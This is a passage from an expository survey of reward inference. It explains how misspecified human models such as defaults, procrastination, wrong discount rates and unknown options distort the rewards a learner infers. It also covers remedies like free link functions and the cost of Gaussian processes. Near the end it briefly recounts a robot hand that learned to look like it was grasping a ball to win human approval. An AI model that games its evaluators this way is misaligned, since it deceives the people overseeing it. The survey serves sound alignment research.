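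R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[max_b Q(s′, b)]

So the person acts exactly as a Boltzmann-rational person with reward R would. Skalse and Abate use this argument when they work out which errors the Boltzmann model can tolerate.

For example, suppose Ana prefers the park but walks to the square nine mornings in ten out of habit. With β = 1, the formulas give a reward of −0.11 for setting out for the square and −2.30 for setting out for the park. The learner infers that she prefers the square by 2.2, and it predicts exactly how often she goes to each place.

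Checking the fit in the same environment cannot reveal this error, because the fit is perfect, and more data only make the learner more confident. A GP prior with full support over states and actions allows rewards arbitrarily close to R, but a narrower prior may not. In the town with 100 places, a reward that depends only on the place has only 100 values to match 300 independent choice probabilities, so it will usually fit badly. The designer can then see that something is wrong, but not whether the fault is in the space of rewards or in the behavioural model.

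### A default that looks like a preference

Suppose Ana orders lunch at work each week and values the hot lunch 1 more than the sandwich. The order form arrives with one of the two already ticked, and she tends to leave the tick in place. This tendency acts like an extra 2 in value for the ticked option. If the sandwich is ticked, the effective difference is 1 − 2 = −1, and she picks the hot lunch 26.9% of the time. If the hot lunch is ticked, the difference is 1 + 2 = 3, and she picks it 95.3% of the time.

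The learner assumes the Bradley-Terry model and does not account for defaults. The table compares two versions of this learner, each trained on equal numbers of both forms. One lets the value of the hot lunch depend on the form, and the other gives the lunch a single value.

| Option already ticked | Hot lunch chosen | Value if free to vary | Single value | Choice rate the single value predicts |
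|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich | 26.9% | −1 | +0.45 | 61.1% |
| Hot lunch | 95.3% | +3 | +0.45 | 61.1% |

The flexible learner fits both rows perfectly but gets the sign wrong in the first. The other learner gets the sign right in both, but its predictions are visibly inaccurate. Bayes' rule still strongly favours the flexible reward. Each choice adds about 0.28 to its log odds on average, so 100 choices multiply the odds by more than a trillion. Hardly any prior that gives the flexible reward nonzero probability would outweigh that.

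If a machine then fills in the forms for Ana using the flexible learner's reward, it will order a sandwich whenever the sandwich has the tick. With the simpler reward, it will order the hot lunch every time, which is what she wants.

The simpler learner avoided a negative value partly by luck. Its single value would also be negative if fewer than about 34% of the forms had the hot lunch ticked. But the designer would still be able to see that it fit poorly, as long as someone compared the two kinds of form.

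A designer who knew about defaults could add the pull to the behavioural model as a second unknown. If the value is v and the pull is d, the data give v − d = −1 and v + d = 3, so v = 1 and d = 2. This works only because the designer assumes that the tick has no effect on how much Ana enjoys her lunch. But she may trust the canteen's suggestions and enjoy a meal more when it is recommended. In that case −1 and +3 are correct, and her choices would look the same.

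### Procrastination and long plans

Steinhardt and Evans simulate an error that builds up over time. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Working gives her a reward of −1, finishing gives her an unknown reward R, and finishing later is very slightly worse. A rational person would do the task on the first day or never, but Alice waits until the last day.

People who discount hyperbolically put off tasks even when they care about them. Suppose Alice values doing a task at −1 and its reward at 9, and the reward arrives a week after she does the work. She divides the value of anything d days away by 1 + d. Working today is worth −1 + 9/8, or about 0.13, to her. Working tomorrow seems to be worth −1/2 + 9/9, or 0.5, so she decides to start tomorrow. The next day she faces the same comparison and puts it off again. On the last day the only alternative is to give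 up the reward, so she works.

Steinhardt and Evans compare two learners. One assumes that Alice is optimal apart from an unknown amount of random noise. After she puts off a task for six days, this learner assigns high probability to the task being worth less to her than the effort. When she finally does the work, its estimate jumps back to roughly where it began, because it now attributes the whole sequence to noise. The other learner also allows for hyperbolic discounting, and it never assigns high probability to Alice not caring about the task. If the observations had ended on day six, nothing in the first learner's data would have suggested a mistake.

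Steinhardt and Evans also describe someone who spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A learner that models her as enjoying boring work predicts her correctly 99% of the time. A learner that models the goal could be right every time, but small errors elsewhere in its model could easily reduce its accuracy by more than that 1%. Suppose the first learner gives boring work a probability of 99% each day, and the second gives each of her actual actions a probability of 94%. The first then assigns the 100 days a probability 1.8 times as high, so Bayesian updating shifts probability towards it, even though its account of what she wants is badly wrong.

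Richer data might favour the true explanation, since someone working towards a goal does boring work in a particular way. Steinhardt and Evans think this is reasonable, but they note that linguists similarly expected models based on sentence structure to outperform models that only track which words follow which, and for a long time the simpler models predicted text better.

In their last example, which is harder to answer, Bob would go on smoking even if an effective treatment were available, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks. The theory that he values smoking correctly predicts his behaviour across a wide range of real and hypothetical situations, so Steinhardt's stricter standard, which requires good predictions in both, would not rule it out. People who know about addiction may judge that Bob doesn't value smoking, but that judgement comes from outside the data on his choices.

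### Errors that do no harm

Some errors in the behavioural model don't matter. Suppose the learner uses the Boltzmann model with an unrestricted reward and has unlimited data. Skalse and Abate prove that it will infer a reward with the right optimal policies whenever the person has some chance of taking every action and the best action is always the most likely. If the pull of the default were 0.5 instead of 2, Ana would pick the hot lunch 62% of the time with the sandwich ticked and 82% of the time otherwise, and the learner would correctly conclude from either form that she prefers the hot lunch. Skalse and Abate also prove that the guarantee fails if the best action is not always the most likely. This is the case for Alice, whose best action on the first day is to work but whose most likely action is to wait.

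Knowing the best action is not always enough, because that action may be unavailable. Suppose Ana orders coffee 60% of the time, tea 30% and water 10%, but prefers water to tea and orders tea only because it comes second on the menu. A learner that ranks drinks by how often she orders them will correctly put coffee first but wrongly put tea above water. If the café runs out of coffee, a machine that relies on this learner will bring her tea.

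Getting the whole ranking of policies right requires much more. Skalse and Abate prove that the person must follow the Boltzmann rule exactly, and that the learner can be wrong only about β, because a wrong β just rescales the reward. Under their definitions, a learner that assumes perfect optimality can't tolerate any error.

### Small errors in the model, large errors in the reward

These results count a learned reward as either right or wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, ask how wrong it can be, which requires a distance between rewards. Straight-line distance is misleading. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 moves it a long way without changing any ranking, whereas rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for coffee are close together and recommend opposite things. Their distance, which they call STARC, takes three steps:

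1. For each of the two rewards, find the smallest reward (by sum of squares) that differs from it only by potential shaping and redistribution over next states.
2. Divide each result by its length, unless it is zero.
3. Take half the straight-line distance between the two.

The distance is 0 if both rewards rank policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite ways. Any reward that makes some policies better than others is at a distance of 0.5 from the zero reward, which makes them all equal. The distance also limits how much true reward a machine can lose by switching to a policy that is at least as good under the learned reward. The loss, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the distance.

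Skalse and Abate first consider people whose behaviour differs slightly from the model. A small difference is guaranteed to cause only a small error in the inferred reward if rewards that are far apart always produce clearly different behaviour. No model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward has this property, including the Boltzmann model. Under that model, Ana chooses a coffee worth 0.01 over no coffee 50.25% of the time, and one worth −0.01 49.75% of the time, so an error of half a percentage point in how often she chooses the coffee reverses the sign of its inferred value.

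That mistake loses her almost no reward. Excluding such tiny rewards would not solve the problem, because shaping can make a reward large without affecting behaviour. In the two-state world, for example, one such reward gives 9 for moving to state 2 and −1 for staying there. Adding 0.01 or −0.01 to its reward for staying in state 2 gives two large rewards that predict nearly identical behaviour but rank policies in opposite orders.

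A wrong discount rate can do more damage. Suppose nothing matters to the person in the two-state world, so she chooses evenly, and her discount rate is 0.95. The learner assumes 0.9. The reward with the 9 in it fits her behaviour perfectly under that assumption, so the learner may infer it. At her real discount rate, however, going to state 2 and staying there is worth

9 − 0.95 / (1 − 0.95) = 9 − 19 = −10

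The same plan was worth 0 at a discount rate of 0.9 and 8 at a rate of 0.5. A machine that acted on this reward at her real discount rate would keep her out of a state that she doesn't mind.

Skalse and Abate prove that even an arbitrarily small error in the discount rate rules out any guarantee of a distance below 0.5. The result holds in any environment where actions make a difference, and for every behavioural model that potential shaping leaves unchanged, which includes all the standard ones. They note that estimates of how steeply people discount vary widely, so errors of this kind are likely.

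For tiny errors, the theorem's worst case requires enormous rewards. If the true rate were 0.901, the plan in the example would be worth only −0.1. It would be worth −100 only if the learner inferred rewards about 1,000 times as large, such as 9,000 for one step. A prior that makes such rewards very improbable would mostly protect against an error of 0.001, but not against one of 0.05.

Skalse and Abate prove the same result for errors about the environment's dynamics. Suppose the learner thinks that Ana's bus is equally likely to go to the café or the library, when in fact it goes to the café 60% of the time. Under the learner's assumption, rewards of 2 for the café and 0 for the library fit her behaviour exactly as well as rewards of −98 and 100, because both pairs average 1. Under the true probabilities, the first pair averages 1.2 and the second −18.8.

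They remark that restricting the space of rewards might avoid some of these failures. Both failures depend on pairs of rewards that look the same under the assumed discount rate or dynamics but very different under the real ones, and a restriction could remove such pairs. But the smaller space must still contain the true reward. Nonparametric priors enlarge the space instead, which makes it more likely to contain the true reward but also lets in more of these pairs.

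In their longer analysis, Skalse and Abate consider whether a learner's preference for some rewards over others could help. By itself it changes little, because the person could have any of the rewards that fit their behaviour. Assumptions about the person alone don't help much either, because for every true reward, some badly wrong one fits the same behaviour. They conclude that combining the two, roughly as a Bayesian learner does when its prior suits the person, leaves most of their results unchanged but opens up further possibilities.

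### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, though they begin with a bad case. When actions are continuous, they can take any data set and construct an imaginary person whose behaviour is as close as one likes to the learner's model in every state, but whose true reward is far from the one the learner infers. This person is biased only towards tiny ranges around the exact actions in the data set. The construction resembles the one in which removing tiny windows around Ana's recorded visit lengths changed the posterior completely. Hong and colleagues consider their own construction too contrived to arise in practice.

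Their main result is a bound on the error:

E‖θ̂ − θ‖² ≤ (2/c) D

Here θ is the vector of true reward parameters and θ̂ is the learner's maximum-likelihood estimate. D is the KL divergence between the person's real behaviour and what the learner's model predicts for her true reward, averaged over the situations she visits. The constant c comes from the assumption of strong log-concavity, meaning that the log-likelihood curves downwards by at least c in every direction.

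The true parameters fit the behaviour worse than a perfect description would, by an amount D. With unlimited data, the estimate θ̂ is the best fit, but it fits no better than a perfect description, so it improves on the true parameters by at most D. Because of the curvature, parameters at a distance d from θ̂ fit worse than θ̂ by at least cd²/2. So if the true parameters are a distance d from θ̂, cd²/2 is at most D.

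Suppose all of Ana's forms have the sandwich ticked, and the learner considers values from −1 to 1 for the hot lunch, which makes c about 0.197. If the pull of the default is 0.2, the learner infers 0.8 instead of 1, and the bound allows an error of up to 0.21. If the pull is 2, the learner infers −1, and the bound allows an error of up to 2.17. The bound is nearly exact in both cases, but it guarantees that the learner gets the sign right only in the first.

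Hong and colleagues also bound D when the person's discount rate differs from the one the learner assumes. The bound is very loose. With two actions, rewards of up to 10 and discount rates of 0.9 and 0.95, it guarantees only that D is at most 400, which is too large to be useful.

The experiments gave better results than the formulas guarantee. In three small grid worlds, the learner had to infer how much a simulated person valued reaching a goal. The person either underestimated the chance of slipping in the wrong direction or discounted the future too steeply. In versions of the game Lunar Lander, the learner had to infer where a simulated pilot was trying to land. The pilots misjudged their engines or were still learning to fly. In every case, when the person diverged only slightly from the model, the inferred reward was only slightly wrong.

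They then collected landings from ten people, who tended to crash early because they didn't allow properly for gravity. They trained a policy to imitate these people and gave the learner a model of human behaviour that mixed this policy with a near-optimal one. The more weight the model gave to the imitation policy, the smaller the error in the inferred landing site. This is encouraging evidence that better models of people lead to better inferred rewards. But most designers don't have a good imitation of the person to mix in, and if they did, they would already have solved much of the problem.

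Skalse and Abate criticise the bound because it uses straight-line distance, so a small error could still reverse the ranking of policies. They also object that it assumes exactly one reward fits the data best, which is rarely true in practice, and that it isn't clear when strong log-concavity holds.

Hong and colleagues anticipate much of this. They say they set ambiguity aside to study misspecification by itself. They measure distance between parameters because nobody knows where a machine will use the reward, and some environments would magnify any small difference. They also describe a simple grid that violates the log-concavity condition, where moving up is best if a parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. They warn that someone who relies on the bound when its condition fails could make catastrophically bad inferences without knowing it.

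The two papers are compatible because they study spaces of very different sizes. Each of Hong and colleagues' experiments had one unknown number, which left the learner little room to absorb a bias. In a larger space, c falls to zero if some change to the reward leaves the observed behaviour the same, and the bound then allows any error. A GP prior permits many such changes, for example to the rewards of outcomes that never appear in the data. The optimistic result therefore doesn't carry over to nonparametric rewards unless something else, such as the prior, limits those changes.

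### Options the person never had

A mistake about the person's options can make the learner infer the opposite of the truth. Suppose all the cafés Ana knows are crowded, and she picks the least crowded of them. The robot's list of her options leaves out the other crowded cafés and includes several quiet ones she has never heard of. The café she picked is the most crowded one on that list, so the robot infers that she likes crowds.

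Freedman and colleagues found this pattern in their grid worlds, where a robot inferred from a poor set of options that the person wanted to walk through lava and take as long as possible. They sorted errors by whether the best option was available to the person and by how the robot's list of options overlapped with the person's. The worst results, with a mean regret of 2.06 and a maximum of almost 25, came when the best option was only on the robot's list and the person also had options that the robot didn't know about. When the best option was still only on the robot's list but that list included everything on the person's, the mean regret was 0.23. It was about 0 when the best option was on both lists. Each figure comes from only 24 simulated cases, and a few extreme ones account for much of the difference.

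A robot's errors about which options a person had can also cancel out on average. Freedman and colleagues consider two lists of options, the person's real one and the one the robot thinks she had. They prove that the expected regret is zero if she would choose the same thing from either list and each list is equally likely to be the real one. Swapping the lists turns a harmful mistake into an equally helpful one. A mistake can help because regret is measured against a robot that knows the person's real options but still has to infer her reward. For example, a robot that wrongly believes she rejected some bad options may become more confident in a conclusion that happens to be true.

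They suggest that designers should err towards assuming too many options. This advice has limits. In the case of the shopper who never noticed the cheaper peanuts, the robot's mistake was to include an option she hadn't considered.

A wider space of rewards doesn't correct any of these mistakes and may make them harder to notice, because a flexible learner can give a low reward to any café that Ana hasn't heard of.

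### Biases that reveal what people want

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested what happens when a learner treats a biased person as noisily rational. They simulated people who were short-sighted, overoptimistic, averse to losses or too confident of their control over chance events. They simulated each bias by changing one part of the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state as the best available reward plus the discounted value of what follows. In their main tests, the learner used exact Bayesian inference to choose among 64 possible rewards in small random environments.

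When the learner wrongly assumed the Boltzmann model, it often did worse than if it had ignored the data and kept its prior. The true reward was always among the 64 candidate rewards, so the error came entirely from the likelihood, and a wider reward space could not have helped.

When the learner modelled the person's bias correctly, however, the bias could help it infer the reward. Every kind of bias except loss aversion had at least one setting at which the learner inferred the reward better than it did from a perfectly rational person. A rational person can reveal less because she may act the same way whatever she wants. In a driving simulation, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars under all four of the rewards that Chan and colleagues tried. One who planned only three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed. From the behaviour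 of the short-sighted driver, the learner typically gave the true reward a probability of about 50%. From that of the driver who planned further ahead, it gave 25%, which is no better than guessing among the four rewards.

The learner didn't need an exact model of the bias. In many cases it did better than with the Boltzmann model as long as it assumed the right type of bias, even at the wrong strength. It also did better when it modelled the wrong form of short-sightedness, for example steep discounting when the person really looked only a fixed number of steps ahead. This agrees with Hong and colleagues' finding that better models lead to better rewards. But the learner again had few rewards to choose from, and each simulated person had only one bias, whereas a real person may procrastinate, follow defaults and also overlook options.

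## Can the model of human behaviour be nonparametric too?

If a fixed behavioural model can mislead a learner, it might help to give the learner a prior over behavioural models as well as rewards. The commenter on Steinhardt's post who expected a capable learner to replace a straight line with a curve was arguing for this. On this view, value learning includes studying how people behave, and the learner should keep revising its theory of people until it finds one that fits.

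The most general version uses a universal prior, which covers every computer program and gives a program of n bits a weight of about 2^(−n). Each program is a candidate theory of how Ana behaves, so the prior rules out no theory that a computer could run. AIXI is an idealised agent that learns about the world with such a prior, and the commenter had in mind an approximation to it that would also have to learn the reward. *Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI value learner* sets out the position more fully. It concedes that no real machine could compute with a universal prior, and proposes that the machine start from informed guesses, choose between theories by running experiments that need few resources, and be cautious because all its theories may be wrong. After a few good updates, the result tends to depend only weakly on the initial guesses.

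That is true of theories that predict different behaviour. But two theories of what Ana wants can agree about everything she would ever do.

### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) had already made this objection in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is her reward function and p is her planner, which turns a reward function into a policy and so contains all her rationality and biases. A pair fits her policy π if p(R) = π.

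Suppose Ana always keeps whatever is already ticked on her lunch form, and orders the hot lunch if nothing is ticked. In fact, she prefers the hot lunch and leaves ticks alone out of inertia. The table shows five pairs that fit her behaviour, and what a machine would order if it maximised the reward in each.

| Planner | Reward | Machine's order: sandwich ticked | Hot lunch ticked | Nothing ticked |
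|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep any tick, otherwise pick the best | Hot lunch 1, sandwich 0 | Hot lunch | Hot lunch | Hot lunch |
| Keep any tick, otherwise pick the worst | Hot lunch −1, sandwich 0 | Sandwich | Sandwich | Sandwich |
| Always pick the best | 1 for whatever Ana orders on that form | Sandwich | Hot lunch | Hot lunch |
| Always pick the worst | −1 for whatever Ana orders on that form | Hot lunch | Sandwich | Sandwich |
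| Order what Ana orders, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Either | Either | Either |

Every pair predicts every order correctly, so the posterior odds between them equal the prior odds. The flexible learner effectively assumed the perfectly rational planner in the third row when it wrongly attributed the default's influence to a preference.

For any policy π, a planner that ignores its input and always returns π fits π whatever the reward is, so without assumptions about the planner, behaviour rules out no reward. A machine that has to act in this situation can't protect itself by choosing a cautious policy. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier theorem showing that for every policy, there is some reward under which the policy's loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

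When the behavioural model was known, watching Ana in a second environment removed most of the ambiguity about her reward. A second environment doesn't help here, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows what the person does in every situation.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

The universal prior favours short programs, and one might expect this to eliminate contrived pairs. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that outputs x. Given any pair that fits, a short extra program can run the planner on the reward and output the policy. Given the policy, another short program can output the rational pair, since its planner just picks the best action and its reward is 1 for whatever the policy does. So there are small constants c₁ and c₂ with

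K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c₁

K(rational pair) ≤ K(π) + c₂

Together these imply that the rational pair is at most c₁ + c₂ bits longer than any other pair that fits, including the right one. If the constants total 20 bits, the right pair can be at most about a million times as probable as the rational one under the prior, and observing more behaviour won't improve those odds. If the right pair is 100 bits longer than the rational one, the odds against it are about 10^30 to one.

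The reversed pair, (−p, −R), is even harder to exclude. Its planner is defined by (−p)(R) = p(−R), so the pair produces the same policy as (p, R), and its program needs only two extra minus signs. Simplicity therefore barely helps distinguish a person who pursues what she wants from one who systematically pursues what she hates.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. The planner that ignores rewards runs about as fast as the policy itself, so a prior that also penalises slow programs still favours that planner. A prior that penalises only complicated rewards favours the zero reward, and one that penalises only complicated planners favours "always pick the best". K also depends on the programming language, and in some language the right pair has the shortest description. But the designer would already have to know the right pair to choose that language.

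The weakest step is the claim, which Armstrong and Mindermann state as a conjecture, that the right pair is much longer than the degenerate ones. They argue that a reasonable pair has to quantify every bias, including oddities like why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that people from different cultures disagree about what counts as a bias, and people even disagree with their own earlier judgements, so choosing one answer takes information that the policy does not contain.

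These arguments show that the right pair is complex, but the policy is complex too. If Ana's brain stores a reward and applies a biased planner to it, the right pair might be the shortest description of her policy, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer because they would have to contain that description. I would not rely on this much, since brains probably don't divide so neatly into a reward and a planner. Even if they did, the right pair would be only a few bits shorter than its reversal.

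### What breaks the tie

The learner in this argument knows all of Ana's behaviour but not how she produces it. Armstrong and Mindermann use a hand of poker to show why evidence about that process could matter. Alice holds a very strong hand and calls, although her opponent Bob is playing as if he has the one hand that beats it. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that she will lose. The two rewards are exact opposites and explain the same call, but the first calculation uses the cards and the second uses Bob's behaviour. Someone who could inspect the calculation could tell them apart if they knew which parts of it represented the cards and which represented Bob, but identifying those parts in a human brain is itself a hard problem.

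The other way to break the tie is to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which concern rewards or planners and can't be learned from observation alone. Two such assumptions are enough for the lunch forms. If a tick doesn't change how much Ana enjoys a meal, her planner can't be perfectly rational or perfectly anti-rational, because both need rewards that depend on the tick. If she orders what she prefers when nothing is ticked, the reversed planner and the one that ignores rewards are ruled out too. Asking Ana what she likes is sensible, but it also relies on an assumption, because her answer is one more action, and under some planner it is only politeness.

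In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano (2015) explains why better prediction can't replace such assumptions. Even if a machine had unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any observations, a perfectly accurate model of her would only let it imitate her. To do better than her, the machine needs a model of her mistakes so that it can identify which parts of her behaviour to drop. Christiano thinks simple error models are adequate in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

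### Learning biases from demonstrations

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much can be learned from a few weak assumptions. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, then added either the assumption that the learner knows the person's reward in some of the tasks or the assumption that the person is close to optimal. KD-BIRL's learned likelihood also depends on tasks with known rewards.

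Their planner is a value iteration network, a neural network whose structure imitates step-by-step planning. It takes a map and a reward and outputs a policy. If the rewards are known for some tasks, the learner trains the network to reproduce the person's behaviour on those tasks, freezes it, and then searches for the rewards that best explain her behaviour in the remaining tasks. If no rewards are known, the learner first trains the network on simulated optimal agents and uses it to infer rewards, then adjusts the network and the rewards together.

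The tests used random 14 by 14 grids with seven rewarding or penalising squares. The simulated demonstrators were optimal, short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, or one of two types of hyperbolic discounter, and each of these six kinds was tested with and without Boltzmann noise. Every learner had 8,000 demonstrated policies, and the learner with known rewards was given the rewards for 7,000 of them. The table shows how much of the possible reward a machine earned by planning with the inferred rewards, averaged over all 12 demonstrators. It also shows how well each learner predicted the optimal demonstrator's actions after the walls had moved.

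| Learner | Reward earned | Actions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes an optimal person | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Assumes a Boltzmann-rational person | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learns the planner from known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learns both, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Learns both from scratch | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The learner that started from scratch predicted actions best but earned almost no reward, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Assuming that people are roughly rational greatly increased the reward but made the predictions worse.

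Learning the planner also beat assuming the wrong one, but the network is only an approximate planner. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planning calculation, the machine earned 98.1% of the possible reward when learning from the optimal demonstrator, against 86.9% and 88.5% for the two successful learned planners. They conclude that approximation loses more reward than learning the bias gains. This conclusion is too pessimistic for noisy people, since the exact planner earned only 8.7% when learning from the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator and averaged 71.9% overall. But nobody will collect 8,000 complete policies from a real person, and a person's biases may also change from task to task.

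### When only the noise is unknown

A less ambitious approach keeps most of the behavioural model and frees one part of it. In comparisons, the natural part to free is the link function Φ, which turns a difference in reward into a choice probability:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ(r(A) − r(B))

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that Φ is the logistic function. The learner could instead assume only that Φ increases and that Φ(0) is one half. Then, if Ana picks A over B more than half the time, A has the higher reward. If she picks A over B more reliably than C over D, the difference in reward between A and B is larger than the difference between C and D.

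When a tenth of Ana's answers were random clicks, no rewards fit her choices under the Bradley-Terry model. With a free link, her true rewards (4 for the café, 1 for the square and 0 for the park) fit exactly, because random clicks only flatten the link's curve. She picks the café over the square 90.7% of the time and the square over the park 70.8% of the time, so the learner can infer that the first pair differs more in reward. If it fixes the park at 0 and the café at 4, the square must be between 0 and 2.

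More options narrow this range. If Ana picks A over B exactly as often as she picks B over C, then B's value is halfway between A's and C's. With enough options, the learner can find a halfway point between any two and build up the whole scale, apart from its zero and its unit.

Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, applies this idea to language models. The goal is the policy π* with the highest average reward among those that stay within a fixed distance of a reference model π_ref. If KL divergence measures the distance, the reward of a response y to a prompt x satisfies

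r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + λ(x)

where β here is a constant set by the distance limit and λ(x) depends only on the prompt. Comparing two responses to one prompt cancels λ(x), and the unknown link absorbs β. So each candidate policy implies a score difference for every pair of responses, and the right policy is one whose score differences explain people's choices through some link. DPO does the same with a logistic link.

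Kallus develops three methods:

- **PSPO** finds the best-fitting increasing link for each candidate policy, then picks the policy with the highest likelihood.
- **OSPO** estimates the link by smoothing the observed choices over the score differences. Small errors in this estimate have only a second-order effect on the policy.
- **RSPO** does not estimate a link. It looks for a policy that gives higher score differences to comparisons the second response won than to those it lost.

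All three converge to the best policy if the set of candidate policies contains it, the data cover the reference model's responses, the responses are varied enough to fix the scale, and some technical conditions hold. The theorem for PSPO gives no rate of convergence. With a moderately rich set of policies, halving the error takes about 16 times as much data for OSPO, and the guarantee for RSPO requires about 4,096 times as much.

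The reversed reward is also a problem for OSPO. Its smoothed link need not increase, so a set of scores and its negative fit equally well. Kallus chooses the version that correlates positively with people's choices. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, though a very mild one.

In simulations with 1,000 comparisons, Kallus varied the link from logistic to one that is nearly flat in the middle. With the nearly flat link, a person picks the better of two options 51% of the time if they differ by 0.5 and 94% if they differ by 2. All the methods did well with the logistic link. As the link moved away from logistic, DPO got worse, PSPO stayed roughly level, and OSPO was best throughout. RSPO was less robust because its practical version replaces the ranking objective with a logistic approximation.

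A test with a small Qwen3 language model and 5,000 prompts gave a similar pattern, except that OSPO and PSPO were less stable and RSPO was the most stable of the three. An existing reward model supplied the "true" rewards and a formula generated the choices, so neither experiment shows what link between rewards and choices holds for real people.

### Using only the direction of a preference

In *Sign-SZPO*, Zhang and Ying (2025) assume even less about the link. Their algorithm improves a policy without estimating a reward. It repeatedly makes a small random change to the policy, generates behaviour from the old and new versions, and collects judgements of which is better. If most judgements favour the new version, it moves the policy in the direction of the change, and otherwise it moves the opposite way. For a small enough change, the sign of the difference in value shows whether moving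 in that direction increases value, so the algorithm doesn't need the size of the difference.

The change can't be too small, or people won't notice it. Random outcomes cause another problem. Suppose one policy always earns 1, while another earns 10 with probability 40% and 0 otherwise. The second policy is better on average, but someone who reliably spots the better outcome will reject that policy in 60% of single comparisons. Zhang and Ying therefore have people compare batches of outcomes, though they admit that people may be bad at averaging over large batches.

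The algorithm provably converges to a policy that no small change improves to first order, up to an error that shrinks with more answers and larger batches. This policy may be only a local optimum. The proof assumes a smooth, symmetric, strictly increasing link that isn't flat at zero.

They trained two simulated robots with simulated choices. ZPG is a similar algorithm that also uses the size of each preference. Both ZPG and DPO assume a logistic link throughout. The table shows the average final return.

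| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic link | HalfCheetah, linear link | Hopper, logistic link | Hopper, linear link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |

Ignoring the size of preferences reduced performance only slightly when the logistic link was right and improved it when the link was wrong. But ZPG still did far better than DPO with the wrong link, so the optimisation method mattered more here than the link.

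### Which human errors a free link covers

A free link covers noise of unknown shape, such as random clicks at a constant rate, an unknown β, or a tendency to overlook small differences. But the noise must follow the same rule for every pair of options. No single link describes Ana's choices if she chooses carefully on quiet mornings and carelessly when she is in a hurry.

Kallus discusses a weaker assumption that allows this, under which the noise can vary from pair to pair as long as Ana picks the better option more than half the time. The learner can then use only which option she tends to pick in each pair. That is enough to identify a linear reward up to scale, but generally not a flexible one, because stretching the reward gaps between options doesn't change which option is better. The gaps matter when outcomes are uncertain, for example if Ana must choose between the square and a bus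 that might go to the café or the park. A designer who makes the noise model this flexible therefore loses much of the intended benefit of a nonparametric reward.

Systematic biases are a different matter. Suppose a photo on the menu makes a dish seem better than it is by an amount b. Ana's choices then follow

P(A preferred to B) = Φ(r(A) + b(A) − r(B) − b(B))

Even if the learner estimates Φ perfectly, it will still infer r + b as her reward. It can remove the bias only if someone tells it that photos affect choices and not enjoyment. With that kind of assumption, a free link can even handle the default on the lunch form. Ana keeps a ticked sandwich 73.1% of the time and a ticked hot lunch 95.3% of the time. If the tick influences her equally for both meals, the hot lunch must be the better one. This link is not symmetric, so Sign-SZPO's guarantee would not apply.

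A free link also fails to describe a town whose residents want different things. In the earlier example, where three quarters of people slightly prefer the café and the rest strongly prefer the park, the café wins 55% of comparisons although the park has the higher average reward. With any increasing link for which Φ(0) is one half, we would wrongly infer that the café has the higher average reward.

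Missing information also changes what people appear to value. In an early OpenAI experiment, people judged videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes approved when the hand was only between the camera and the ball, because it looked like a grasp. A learner with a free link would correctly infer that they preferred these videos, and would reward the robot for appearing to hold the ball.

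## What does nonparametric reward inference cost to compute?

Learning with a nonparametric prior over rewards takes a lot of compute for two reasons. A Gaussian process (GP) has to track how the rewards at every pair of inputs vary together, and a learner that uses demonstrations has to solve a planning problem for every reward function it considers. Researchers have found ways to reduce both computations, but some of these methods make the learner overconfident.

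### The covariance matrix

An exact GP on n inputs stores n² covariances, and the time to solve the resulting equations grows as n³. The table assumes eight bytes per number.

| Inputs | Memory for the covariances | Time, relative to 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.8 GB | 1 |
| 100,000 | 80 GB | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 8 TB | 1,000,000 |

Noack, Risser and colleagues (2025), in *gp2Scale*, note that this has led to a widespread belief that GPs suit only data sets of fewer than 10,000 points. They add that memory is often the worse problem, because running a computer for longer doesn't give it more memory.

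One person's comparisons will rarely reach these limits. Each mini-golf player answered 15 questions, which involved at most 30 different shots. If Ana answered one question a minute for eight hours a day, she would need more than 100 days to compare 100,000 different options. The limits matter more for pooled data, such as the comparisons behind language-model reward models, and for demonstrations. A robot that records ten states a second collects 100,000 of them in under three hours.

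The usual remedy, which GPIRL uses, is to store rewards at only m inducing points, where m is much smaller than n. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives the amount of computation as roughly nm² + m³. With 100,000 inputs and 500 inducing points, that is about 40,000 times less computation than n³. A widely used version by Michalis Titsias also moves the inducing points during training to where the function needs more detail.

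A learner that uses inducing points can't represent detail between them. Covering each feature's range with five points takes 125 inducing points for three features, but almost 10 million for ten. Inducing points therefore help most when the reward depends on few features or the data occupy a small part of the feature space.

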